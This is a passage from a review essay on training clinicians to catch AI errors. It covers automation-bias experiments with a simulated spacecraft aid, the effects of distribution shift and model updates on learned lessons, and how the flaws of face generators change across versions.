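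People sometimes make the connection unprompted. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found substantial transfer without a hint even when several days separated the two problems. They propose that people recall an earlier case when the features it shares with the new one together provide a strong enough reminder. This resembles the K and threshold of the 2021 model.

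Holyoak and Koh distinguish surface features, such as armies or tumours, from structural features, which matter to the solution. Both influenced whether people transferred a solution from one problem to another. With AI errors, the surface is what the scan shows, and the structure is the reason the AI went wrong. Suppose the software marks a scar as an infection because it has no access to the patient's surgical history. It might also mark a small lump as harmless because it has no access to last year's scan, in which the lump was half the size. One error is a false alarm and the other is a miss, and the images look nothing alike. A resident who has learned to watch out for scars will get no help with the lump, but she might catch it if she has learned that the software has no access to the patient's history.

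### Comparing several cases

Teachers can help people draw the more general lesson. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that people rarely transfer a solution unprompted from a few examples that look unlike the new problem. But they can do it if the training helps them work out what the examples have in common.

The best-supported way to help people generalise from examples is to have them compare cases side by side. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments. Comparison improved learning by 0.50 standard deviations relative to alternatives such as studying cases one at a time or ordinary teaching. At that effect size, the average person who compared cases would outscore about 69% of those who didn't.

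Alfieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which four-year-olds learned an invented word, "blicket", from either one hat or two. Children who saw both a baseball cap and a fedora were more willing to call a sombrero a blicket than an igloo, which has a similar shape and colour. Those who saw only one hat were still unsure what the word meant. Seeing two hats let children rule out features that the hats didn't share.

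The effect was larger when teachers asked learners to look for similarities and when they explained the general principle after the comparison. It was also larger for material that learners had to perceive, which is encouraging for radiology. But learners did better on immediate tests than on later ones, and radiologists may not see a relevant failure for months.

The 2021 experiment offers some direct evidence about AI errors. Its third group received lessons without the contrasting questions or the lists of typical words. In that group, 14 of the 50 people drew the right lessons, compared with 25 in the group that had both, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups also studied different questions, and the third group read half of its questions without having to answer them, so the contrasts may not explain the whole difference.

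Research on learning from other people's mistakes suggests more modest gains. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. The average benefit was only 0.14 standard deviations, but it was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves. The learners in these studies were learning a subject, whereas clinicians in error-exposure training need to learn to tell when someone else's answer is wrong. Still, showing clinicians AI failures without explanations would probably be a poor use of their time.

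Comparing a failure with a success doesn't always help either. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* reports that students who compared incorrect and correct examples directly learned no more than students who studied them one after the other. In one case, comparison was worse for some students, possibly because it overwhelmed them.

All of this assumes that the failures share a pattern that people can recognise. Mozannar and colleagues sorted the questions put to a real model into groups and found one on which the model did badly. Many of the questions in that group asked what two people or things had "in common", and comparing a few of them would probably teach the pattern. But when they grouped the questions by the model's internal representation of them, they found another weak group, looked through the examples and saw no theme.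 Clinicians who compared failures like these might learn nothing that would help them with the next one.

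## Training on one failure type and meeting another on the same system

A resident who has practised only on an AI's false alarms will eventually see a scan where the AI misses something. Psychologists in Berlin studied a similar situation between 2006 and 2012, using engineering students and a simulated spacecraft. The experiments are small and predate modern medical AI, but they test the second degree of novelty, an untaught type of failure on the same system, more directly than the studies of language models described so far.

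### The spacecraft and its automated aid

The student looks after a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems normally run by themselves, keeping oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and the student has to find the fault and order the right repair.

An automated aid called AFIRA helps with this. When it detects a fault, it raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps to take. It can therefore lead to omission errors, when it gives no alarm for a real fault, and to commission errors, when it raises an alarm but shows the wrong diagnosis.

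Students can check the aid against the raw readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading appears only when the student clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows what each student checked and when. Clicks while the aid is silent show that the student is looking for faults it may have missed, as a radiologist would when searching a scan that the AI has left unmarked. Clicks between an alarm and a repair order show that the student is checking the diagnosis, as a radiologist would when judging a region that the AI has marked.

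Students also have two side tasks, which keep them busy. They record one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

### Two experiments in opposite directions

In work published in 2006 and 2008, Dietrich Manzey, Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper let some students practise with an aid that sometimes gave false diagnoses, and only told the others that it might fail. Students who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, the 2006 data suggested that they looked at the readings no more often than the others while the aid was silent. The researchers had not set out to test this, so they treated it as a finding to follow up.

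In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) then reversed the experiment. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. They told everyone that the aid could fail and should be cross-checked. During an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid missed two for one group and none for the other, and every diagnosis it gave was correct. The students who experienced the misses recorded each one they noticed and got feedback on how well they had done.

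The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Trained on two misses | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
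| Omission errors at the second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of the relevant readings checked after an alarm | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with misses made people watch the readings more closely while the aid was silent, and far fewer overlooked the first fault it missed. But the practice did not make them check diagnoses more carefully, and most followed the false one. Together with the earlier work, this suggests that people learn to distrust a particular function of a system, here the alarm or the diagnosis, rather than the system as a whole.

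What people learn about one function of an aid can apply to many types of fault. Someone who regularly checks the readings when the aid reports no fault has a chance of catching any fault it misses, whether a leaking valve or a broken sensor.

The percentages for the first miss fit 2 of 11 trained students and 8 of 10 warned ones, which adds up to 21 people, not 23. Even if the missing two were both warned students who caught the fault, the comparison would be 2 of 11 with 8 of 12, which is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

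### One failure in use taught about as much as the training

The trained group's advantage almost disappeared at the aid's second miss. The warned students had just seen the aid fail for the first time, and their omission errors fell from 80% to 22.2%. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during use as the trained group had learned from two in training.

On these figures, the training helped with the first miss but hardly at all after that. That could still matter a lot in a hospital, where each clinician's first miss involves a patient.

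Clinicians may also learn less from their first miss than the students did. In the simulation, the readings soon went far out of range when nobody responded to a fault, so the students had a good chance of discovering that they had missed it. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the AI also missed may find out a year later or never. Training could therefore matter more in radiology than it did in Berlin, because it guarantees that people learn about the failure.

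The second miss came only three faults after the first, so the experiment can't show how long either lesson lasts.

### Why the false diagnosis still worked

At the final fault, 17 of the 23 students followed a false diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. On the first nine faults, the other six had checked an average of 89% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 49% for those 17. Checking diagnoses seems to have protected students, but practice with misses didn't make them check more.

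The comparison of commission errors is an imperfect test of whether experiencing misses makes people more careful about false diagnoses. Before the aid gave its false diagnosis, it had also missed two faults while the warned group was using it. Both groups had therefore experienced misses, and neither had experienced a false diagnosis. If experiencing misses does make people more careful about diagnoses, the warned group would have benefited too, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

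The first nine faults provide a fairer comparison, because the warned students had not yet seen the aid fail. Even on those faults, the trained group checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than the warned group.

Trusting the diagnoses was also quite reasonable. The trained students had seen 19 correct ones in a row before the false one, eight in practice and 11 in the test. Apart from the general warning at the start, nothing suggested that this part of the aid was unreliable. Under the 2021 model by Mozannar and colleagues, a displayed diagnosis looked nothing like a missing alarm, so the students relied on what they already believed, which the correct diagnoses had strengthened.

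### How large an effect the study could have missed

The study found no difference between the groups, but with only 23 people it could have missed a useful effect. Bahner and colleagues report that commission errors were split almost equally between the groups, which would mean that about 8 of 11 trained students and 9 of 12 warned ones made them.

Suppose that 9 of the 12 warned students (75%) followed the false diagnosis. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, the difference would have been statistically significant only if no more than 3 of the 11 trained students (27%) had followed it.

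If practice with misses truly halved the risk of following a false diagnosis, from 75% to 37.5%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 75% to 50%.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 36 percentage points fewer commission errors to 31 points more. Some transfer is therefore possible, but it was probably much weaker than the training's direct effect, which was to cut omission errors at the first miss by 62 points.

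A later experiment with 45 people, on a similar simulation, is consistent with these findings. Some participants trained with an aid that missed faults, some with one that misdiagnosed them and some with one that never failed. A week later, they encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained on misses showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The groups also differed in trust after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

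### Which failure does more harm

Across all participants in the same experiment, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found something similar in another process-control simulation. After participants got used to an aid that was always right, it failed for the first time, giving one group no advice and the other wrong advice. Both failures reduced accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it much more.

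It isn't clear that a hospital with time to teach only one type of failure should teach about wrong advice, because missing advice isn't quite the same as a missing alarm. Someone who knows there is a fault but gets no diagnosis can look for the cause, while someone who gets no alarm may not know there is anything to look for. In the Berlin experiment, 80% of the warned students overlooked the first fault the system missed, about as many as later followed the false diagnosis.

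The order may even be the reverse in mammography, since readers in the study by Taib and colleagues did worse when the AI missed a cancer and better when it raised a false alarm. Hospitals should probably find out which failures their own staff overlook before choosing what to teach.

### Does distrust spread?

Older evidence suggests that distrust can spread within a system. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), people ran a simulated industrial process and rated their trust in its automation. When one function of an automatic component performed badly, they also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component or in other systems.

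The alarm and the diagnosis in Berlin came from the same aid, so on this evidence the distrust should have spread from one to the other. One possible explanation is that Muir and Moray's finding is about how much people said they trusted each function, while Bahner and colleagues recorded what people checked and which errors they made. The Berlin students may have trusted the diagnoses less without checking them more.

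In Lopez (2022), *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, participants used a simulated smart system with several components, first with everything working perfectly and then with one component right only 60% of the time. When a single voice assistant spoke for the whole system, people's trust changed for every component. When there were four assistants, trust fell only for the unreliable component. But in both versions, people reduced their use of only the unreliable component.

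This explanation isn't complete, because Muir and Moray also found that people's trust closely tracked how much they used the automation. Still, it is a reason not to judge a course by a questionnaire, because residents who say after a session on false alarms that they trust the AI less may search unmarked scans no more carefully than before.

Bahner and colleagues think it is good for people to trust an aid's functions to different degrees. If its alarms are unreliable but its diagnoses are excellent, people should distrust the alarms and keep using the diagnoses, because distrusting the whole aid would waste good advice.

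Treating the two functions separately leaves people unprepared when the second is also unreliable and nobody has shown them that it is. People can't tell from the first function's failures whether the second is unreliable, so they need evidence about the second too. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

A hospital could follow this advice more easily than it could cover every type of failure, because it can usually list an AI's functions in advance. For example, a chest X-ray product might mark suspicious areas, leave others unmarked, measure nodules and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Residents could practise on failures of each function. They might still meet an unfamiliar failure in one of them, but they would have seen each function go wrong.

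### How long the effect of one failure lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger Berlin experiment on whether one false diagnosis protects people against another. The experiment tests only the first degree of novelty, a new case of a taught type, but it shows how much training can achieve when the failure matches. The aid gave all 88 engineering students a false diagnosis at the end of the session, and it gave half of them one at the start as well. Either five or 20 correct diagnoses came in between.

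Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail (20%) followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). Both groups had been told beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

The early failure affected people's checking for longer than it affected their trust. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took most of the session to recover. But throughout the session they checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure.

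So people may keep a useful habit after the feeling that prompted it has faded, but the session lasted only about two hours. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real workplaces, and that it is hard to say how much the short sessions distort the results.

The type of failure that people had seen does not explain the whole gap between 5% here and 74% in the 2008 experiment. Even students who had never seen this aid fail followed the false diagnosis only 20% of the time in the larger experiment. The two experiments used different versions of the simulation, and students in the later one had to pass a skills test to take part, so only comparisons within each experiment show what the training did.

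### Checking without seeing

More checking doesn't always lead to fewer errors. In the 2008 experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong.

Reichenbach and colleagues investigated why this happens. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. The 11 students who followed the false diagnosis fell into three groups:

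- Six had not looked at all the necessary readings.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was actually much too low.
- One had seen the contradictory readings and remembered them, but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why.

An earlier experiment in the 2012 paper suggests the same conclusion. Of 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had checked everything they needed to. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent no extra time. Manzey and colleagues use the term "looking-but-not-seeing" for checking the right information without noticing the error.

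People whose error-exposure training tells them to check every AI result could still open the earlier scan, glance at it and sign the report. The Berlin students could be sure of an answer if they paid attention, because the readings clearly contradicted the false diagnosis. But scans are often ambiguous, and a radiologist can look at the right spot with full attention and still be unsure.

A feedback session could address inattentive checking by asking trainees what they saw as well as where they looked. For example, a resident who says "I compared it with last year's scan" would also have to say how large the lump was on that scan. The Berlin researchers used such questions to find out why people made mistakes, but did not test whether asking them improves performance.

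### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Taken literally, this would mean hospitals should not expect much from error-exposure training.

The Berlin results support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated, because a few students still made the kind of error they had been exposed to.

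But Manzey's own experiments contradict the claim if it means that training makes no useful difference. Practice with misses sharply reduced omission errors at the first miss afterward, and one early false diagnosis sharply reduced later commission errors. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure to automation bias, and suggested considering it when training operators.

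The part about instructions is harder to judge because every group in these experiments got a clear warning. Many students still made errors, so a warning is not enough, but we can't tell from these experiments how much worse people would have done without one.

The claim is best supported for failures of a function that the training left out. The Berlin researchers found no sign that exposure to failures helped people catch these, though their study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. More recent work has not settled the matter. For example, *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how experience with a decision aid and the visibility of its errors affect how well people judge its reliability, but not whether seeing it fail in one way prepares them for another.

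## When patients, equipment or the model change

A hospital that trains its residents on an AI's failures in January may have different patients, a new scanner or a new version of the software by December. The Berlin students practised and took the test with the same kind of aid on the same simulated spacecraft, so they faced no such changes. How much earlier training still helps depends on what has changed.

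### Three kinds of shift

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a difference in P(X, Y) between training and use. X is the input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y is the right answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs.

The three traditional kinds of shift are called covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022). In the table, P(Y | X) is the chance of disease given a particular scan, and P(X | Y) is how often each kind of scan occurs among people with the disease, or among people without it. The examples are invented.

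| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | What a given scan means, P(Y \| X) | Software built on adults' X-rays starts to receive children's |
| Prior probability shift | How common the disease is, P(Y) | What the disease looks like, P(X \| Y) | Software built in an emergency department moves to a clinic for routine check-ups |
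| Concept shift | What a given scan means, P(Y \| X) | Often the inputs themselves | A new virus causes lung shadows that used to mean bacterial pneumonia |

After a covariate shift, the AI may make errors unlike any in the failure library. In the 2021 model by Mozannar and colleagues, a clinician who meets such an error acts as she would have without the course. After a prior probability shift, the errors look the same as the ones she studied, but a given alarm is now more or less likely to be false. Concept shift is the worst for training, because a scan can look just like one that the AI read correctly during the course but now have a different correct reading. What she learned would then make her more confident in a wrong reading.

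Several things often change at once. A new scanner mainly changes the inputs, but if the hospital bought it to open a screening service, the disease will also be rarer among the patients scanned.

### A change that no single case reveals

Suppose the software raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). It moves from a department where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do. The share of alarms that are correct is:

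(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 1,000 patients in each department, this gives:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |

The software is as good as before, and its false alarms look like the ones in the first department. A resident who learned there to recognise scars that the software marks as pneumonia will still recognise them. But she will have trouble with faint shadows that she can't judge by eye. In the first department, she was right to expect half the alarms on these shadows to be correct. Now only about one in six is, and she can't tell that from the image.

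She could find out by counting how many alarms are correct. If half of all alarms were still correct, there would be about a 5% chance that two or fewer of the next ten were correct. At the new rate, the chance is about 81%. So if somebody told her the outcomes, ten alarms would often be enough to make her suspicious. A course that taught her only what false alarms look like would not prompt her to keep this count.

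Prevalence rarely changes on its own. Patients at a routine clinic probably have earlier and milder disease than those in an emergency department, which would also lower the software's sensitivity.

A change of equipment can be just as hard to see in a single image but much easier to see in results totalled over many images. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI on three years of mammograms from a UK screening programme. At the threshold chosen in advance, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests, compared with about 5% recalled by the programme. Adjusting the threshold for the site lowered the AI's figure to 13.0%. The AI's recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, so the researchers had to set a separate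 threshold for each version of the machines' software.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

The best-known clinical case is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the alert, which used a model from the health-records company Epic, failed early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 brought in many patients whose fevers came from a virus, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on. The model began to raise false alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital's clinical AI committee switched it off.

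Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% after the first Covid-19 cases arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. This was largely a concept shift, since the same fever now meant something different. The number of alerts revealed the problem, so nobody had to recognise an unfamiliar error on an individual patient.

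If the pandemic had instead made the model send fewer alerts, the problem would have been much harder to notice. Staff would have been interrupted less often and perhaps been grateful. They would have discovered the sepsis cases it missed one at a time, if at all.

Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to watch for predictions that don't fit their own judgement, and hospitals to have a technical team that can investigate. Error-exposure training could plausibly help clinicians notice such predictions. But a clinician who sees one odd alert can't tell whether it is an ordinary error or the first sign of a shift, so someone has to combine her report with those of her colleagues.

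### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

Several experiments have tested whether people rely on an AI less when it meets data unlike its training data. The results don't agree.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied on a model more for unfamiliar data than for familiar data, when they should have relied on it less. Making people aware that the model might do worse on some data reduced this over-reliance. Showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help.

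Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, got results that look more encouraging. They built simple AI models for two tasks and deliberately left some kinds of case out of the training data. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or, in a second dataset, reoffend within two years. The training data for this task excluded defendants younger than 25 or 26. In the second task, people guessed someone's profession from a short online biography, and the training data excluded biographies of fewer than 281 characters.

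For each dataset, the researchers recruited 1,296 people online and randomly divided them into six groups. One group got no help from the AI. Two groups saw its predictions and explanations during a practice session but not in the test, and three saw them in both. The practice session had at most six examples and was meant to show how the AI weighed the evidence, so it didn't train people on a set of known AI failures. Everyone then judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones.

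With the first set of defendants, all six groups agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant's age was unfamiliar. With the second set, three of the six groups did. This could be the main evidence that people catch unfamiliar errors without being taught about them. Liu, Lai and Tan suggest that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes in such cases.

However, one of the six groups never saw a prediction, so its members can't have noticed the AI's errors. In the first dataset, their guesses too matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants. The other groups' lower agreement could also reflect what they would have guessed on their own, rather than any skill at noticing errors.

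A better test is to compare people who saw the AI's predictions with people who didn't, on the same unfamiliar cases. In the first dataset, people who saw predictions during the test gave the same wrong answers as the AI significantly more often than the group with no AI help. The same was true of the biographies, and of two of the three groups who saw predictions in the second set of defendants. So seeing the predictions made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, even on cases unlike its training data.

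The accuracy figures for people and AI working separately also show why a smaller gap between them needn't mean that people have noticed anything.

| Dataset | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants, reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
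| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People, like the AI, did worse on the young defendants. They matched the AI only because its accuracy fell more. When people and the AI worked together on unfamiliar cases, none of the groups was significantly more accurate than the AI alone.

With the biographies, however, people who saw the AI's predictions were no less likely to accept a wrong one on a short, unfamiliar biography than on a long one, and they were generally more likely to accept a right one. Liu, Lai and Tan think people felt surer of themselves when they had more text to read, and so overruled the AI more often when it was correct. If they are right, people's reliance depended on their confidence in their own reading, which had little to do with how familiar the case was to the AI.

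The biography results offer some hope for medicine. People agreed with the AI much more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and on unfamiliar biographies the gap was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups. On unfamiliar defendant cases, only one of the three groups that saw predictions showed a significant gap. A biography often contains enough information to check the AI's answer, while a defendant's age and record don't determine what he will do next. Similarly, a radiologist looking at a clear fracture can catch the AI's error without knowing anything about its training data. If she sees only a faint shadow, the image may not contain enough information to do that.

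People also sometimes reject an AI's advice for the wrong reason. In a pilot study with 15 people, mostly students, the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. One participant thought it should suggest the opposite. The researchers suggest that the pattern may be real, because people facing serious charges have more to lose by misbehaving. Someone who learns to distrust an AI whenever its reasoning looks odd will overrule some correct predictions.

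### Mixed cases and warnings

Most hospitals will get unfamiliar cases mixed in with familiar ones, which seems to be particularly hard to handle. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would adjust the predictions more on cases unlike the AI's training data, but those who got both kinds of case adjusted them by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who got only one kind.

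This suggests that people can adapt when all the data is unfamiliar, but have trouble telling familiar cases from unfamiliar ones when the two are mixed. Staff might therefore find it easier if a hospital replaces all its scanners at once than if it replaces only one and sends images from the old and new scanners to the same reading list.

Warning labels on unfamiliar cases cut the distance from the best prediction by 35%, reassuring labels on familiar cases cut it by 28%, and using both cut it by 49%. The labels also worked when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

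Error-exposure training can't replace such a label, because a clinician has no way of knowing what the AI was trained on. The label requires software that can recognise unusual inputs. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) explores this approach for medical diagnosis. But a warning about unusual inputs wouldn't help in the prevalence example, where every scan is ordinary. The software could also have given no warning for a feverish patient in Michigan whose readings were all within the usual range.

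A vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough, because accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show users how far to trust a system on data from somewhere else (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024, *To Err Is AI!*).

All the experiments described so far changed the inputs. Research on the models themselves also tends to study changes in inputs, and Liu, Wang and colleagues caution that findings about model performance can fail to hold when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Findings about people may also fail to hold in that case.

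It is also hard to predict where people will make up for an AI's weaknesses. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests formulas that combine human and AI forecasts, fitting each formula on all topics but one and trying it on the remaining topic. On some topics, the formula did about as well as one fitted to that topic, and on one group of questions about prices it did better. On others, the relationship between human and AI forecasts shifted. If a formula fitted to data doesn't reliably carry over to a new topic, a clinician's sense of when to overrule the AI may not either.

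### When the AI has learned the wrong cue

Some shifts make an AI less accurate because it relied on a coincidence in its training data. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, a non-causal link that changes in new data. For example, if most elderly patients in the training data had pneumonia, a model could learn to diagnose pneumonia from age. It would do well until it was used at a hospital where elderly patients had other illnesses.

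*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether clinicians would catch a model like this. The researchers gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about the likely causes. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, one version of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, whatever the X-ray showed.

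The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and 61.7% with the biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used for its prediction. For the biased model, these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians could in principle have noticed the error. Accuracy with the biased model was 63.9% when explanations were shown, but the improvement could be due to chance.

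Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three from a sound model, so they had little opportunity to work out the pattern. The experiment also did not directly test error-exposure training, because nobody had taught the clinicians to recognise a biased model. It does show that clinicians without such training can have the evidence of a failure in front of them and still follow the AI, much like the Berlin students who checked all the right readings but ordered the wrong repair.

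Warning people about AI bias and error might help. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that such warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up. This outcome is different from clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, so the finding doesn't contradict Jabbour and colleagues.

### How an update can make old lessons wrong

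A change in patients or equipment leaves the AI itself the same, but an update replaces it. Training that helped people catch the old version's failures can then become harmful, even when the new version is better.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show surgical scars. It gets 80 of the scar scans wrong and 20 of the others, so it is right 90% of the time. A resident has learned to ignore the AI on scar scans, where she is right 85% of the time on her own, and to follow it on everything else. The vendor then releases a version that reads every scar scan correctly but gets 50 of the other 900 wrong, including the 20 the old version got wrong.

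| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Resident who follows the AI on everything | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Resident trained on the old version | 96.5% | 93.5% |

Training raised the resident's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points before the update but lowers it by 1.5 points afterwards, leaving her less accurate than a colleague who never questions the AI. That gap comes entirely from the training, which now leads her to overrule correct readings on scars and get 15 of them wrong. The 30 new errors on other scans lower both people's scores equally, but they explain why hers fell from 96.5% to 93.5%.

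Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that people can perform worse with an AI after it becomes more accurate. In an online game, participants learned from feedback when to accept an AI's recommendations. The AI then improved from 80% to 85% accuracy. When it made new errors in cases where participants had learned to trust it, the team's performance fell.

The same researchers propose a measure of how well an update preserves what users have learned:

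compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example above, the old version got 900 scans right and the new one still gets 870 of those right, so compatibility is 96.7%. Even a high score can therefore accompany a worse result for the trained resident. The measure counts new errors but not the old weaknesses that the update has fixed, which also make a lesson out of date. Bansal and colleagues also describe a retraining method that penalises new errors, which gives users more stability but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

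The new errors may also differ in kind from the old ones. Suppose an AI that drafts clinical notes used to invent findings, but a new version rarely does so and more often omits things the patient said. A doctor trained on the old version's failures might check every finding in the note without checking for omissions.

A product built on a language model usually includes the vendor's written instructions to the model. If the vendor rewrites these, the same model may start to make different mistakes, and a failure library collected before the change may no longer match them.

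Hospitals can check for outdated lessons fairly easily. After each update, they could run the cases in the failure library through the new version and stop teaching any pattern that it now handles well. To find new errors, they would also need cases that the old version got right and whose diagnoses are certain. In the example, a random sample of 200 such scans would include about seven that the new version gets wrong. Seven errors might be enough to show that something had changed, but probably not what the new errors have in common.

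Retraining the staff is slower than updating the model. The resident who ignores the AI on scars will keep disagreeing with it after the update. Unless someone tells her who was right, each disagreement will look to her like another of the failures she learned about.

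## What training to spot AI-generated faces shows about signs that disappear

A model update can make lessons about an AI's failures out of date, and something similar happens with training to spot AI-generated faces. In experiments, researchers teach people the visible flaws of one image generator, such as mismatched earrings or a tooth in the middle of the mouth, but then a new generator comes out that draws earrings and teeth properly. Image generators have changed several times in a few years, so these experiments offer some evidence on what happens when the signs people learned disappear.

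Someone looking at a photograph of a face has to decide whether AI made it, while a clinician knows that the advice comes from an AI and has to decide whether it is wrong. A radiologist can also read the scan herself, so she may catch an error that carries no familiar sign. Someone looking at a stranger's photograph has little other evidence, so losing the familiar signs probably matters more for spotting AI-generated faces than for radiology.

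### How flaws change from one generator to the next

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators. Three were GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The fourth, Stable Diffusion 3.5, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The fifth was the OpenAI generator available through GPT-5 in 2025. The table shows how common some of the flaws were in four of the five.

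| Flaw | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses that differ left and right | Over 50% | Over 50% | None | None |
| Earrings that differ left and right | Over 50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Malformed teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Hair that merges with the skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly smooth skin | None | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
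| Overly perfect, idealised look | None | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

The percentages for glasses and earrings are based only on faces with those items. Only two of the 13 kinds of flaw in the StyleGAN2 faces also appeared in the GPT-5 faces, which had three other kinds. A different annotator labelled each generator's faces, so some of the differences may come from the annotators, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

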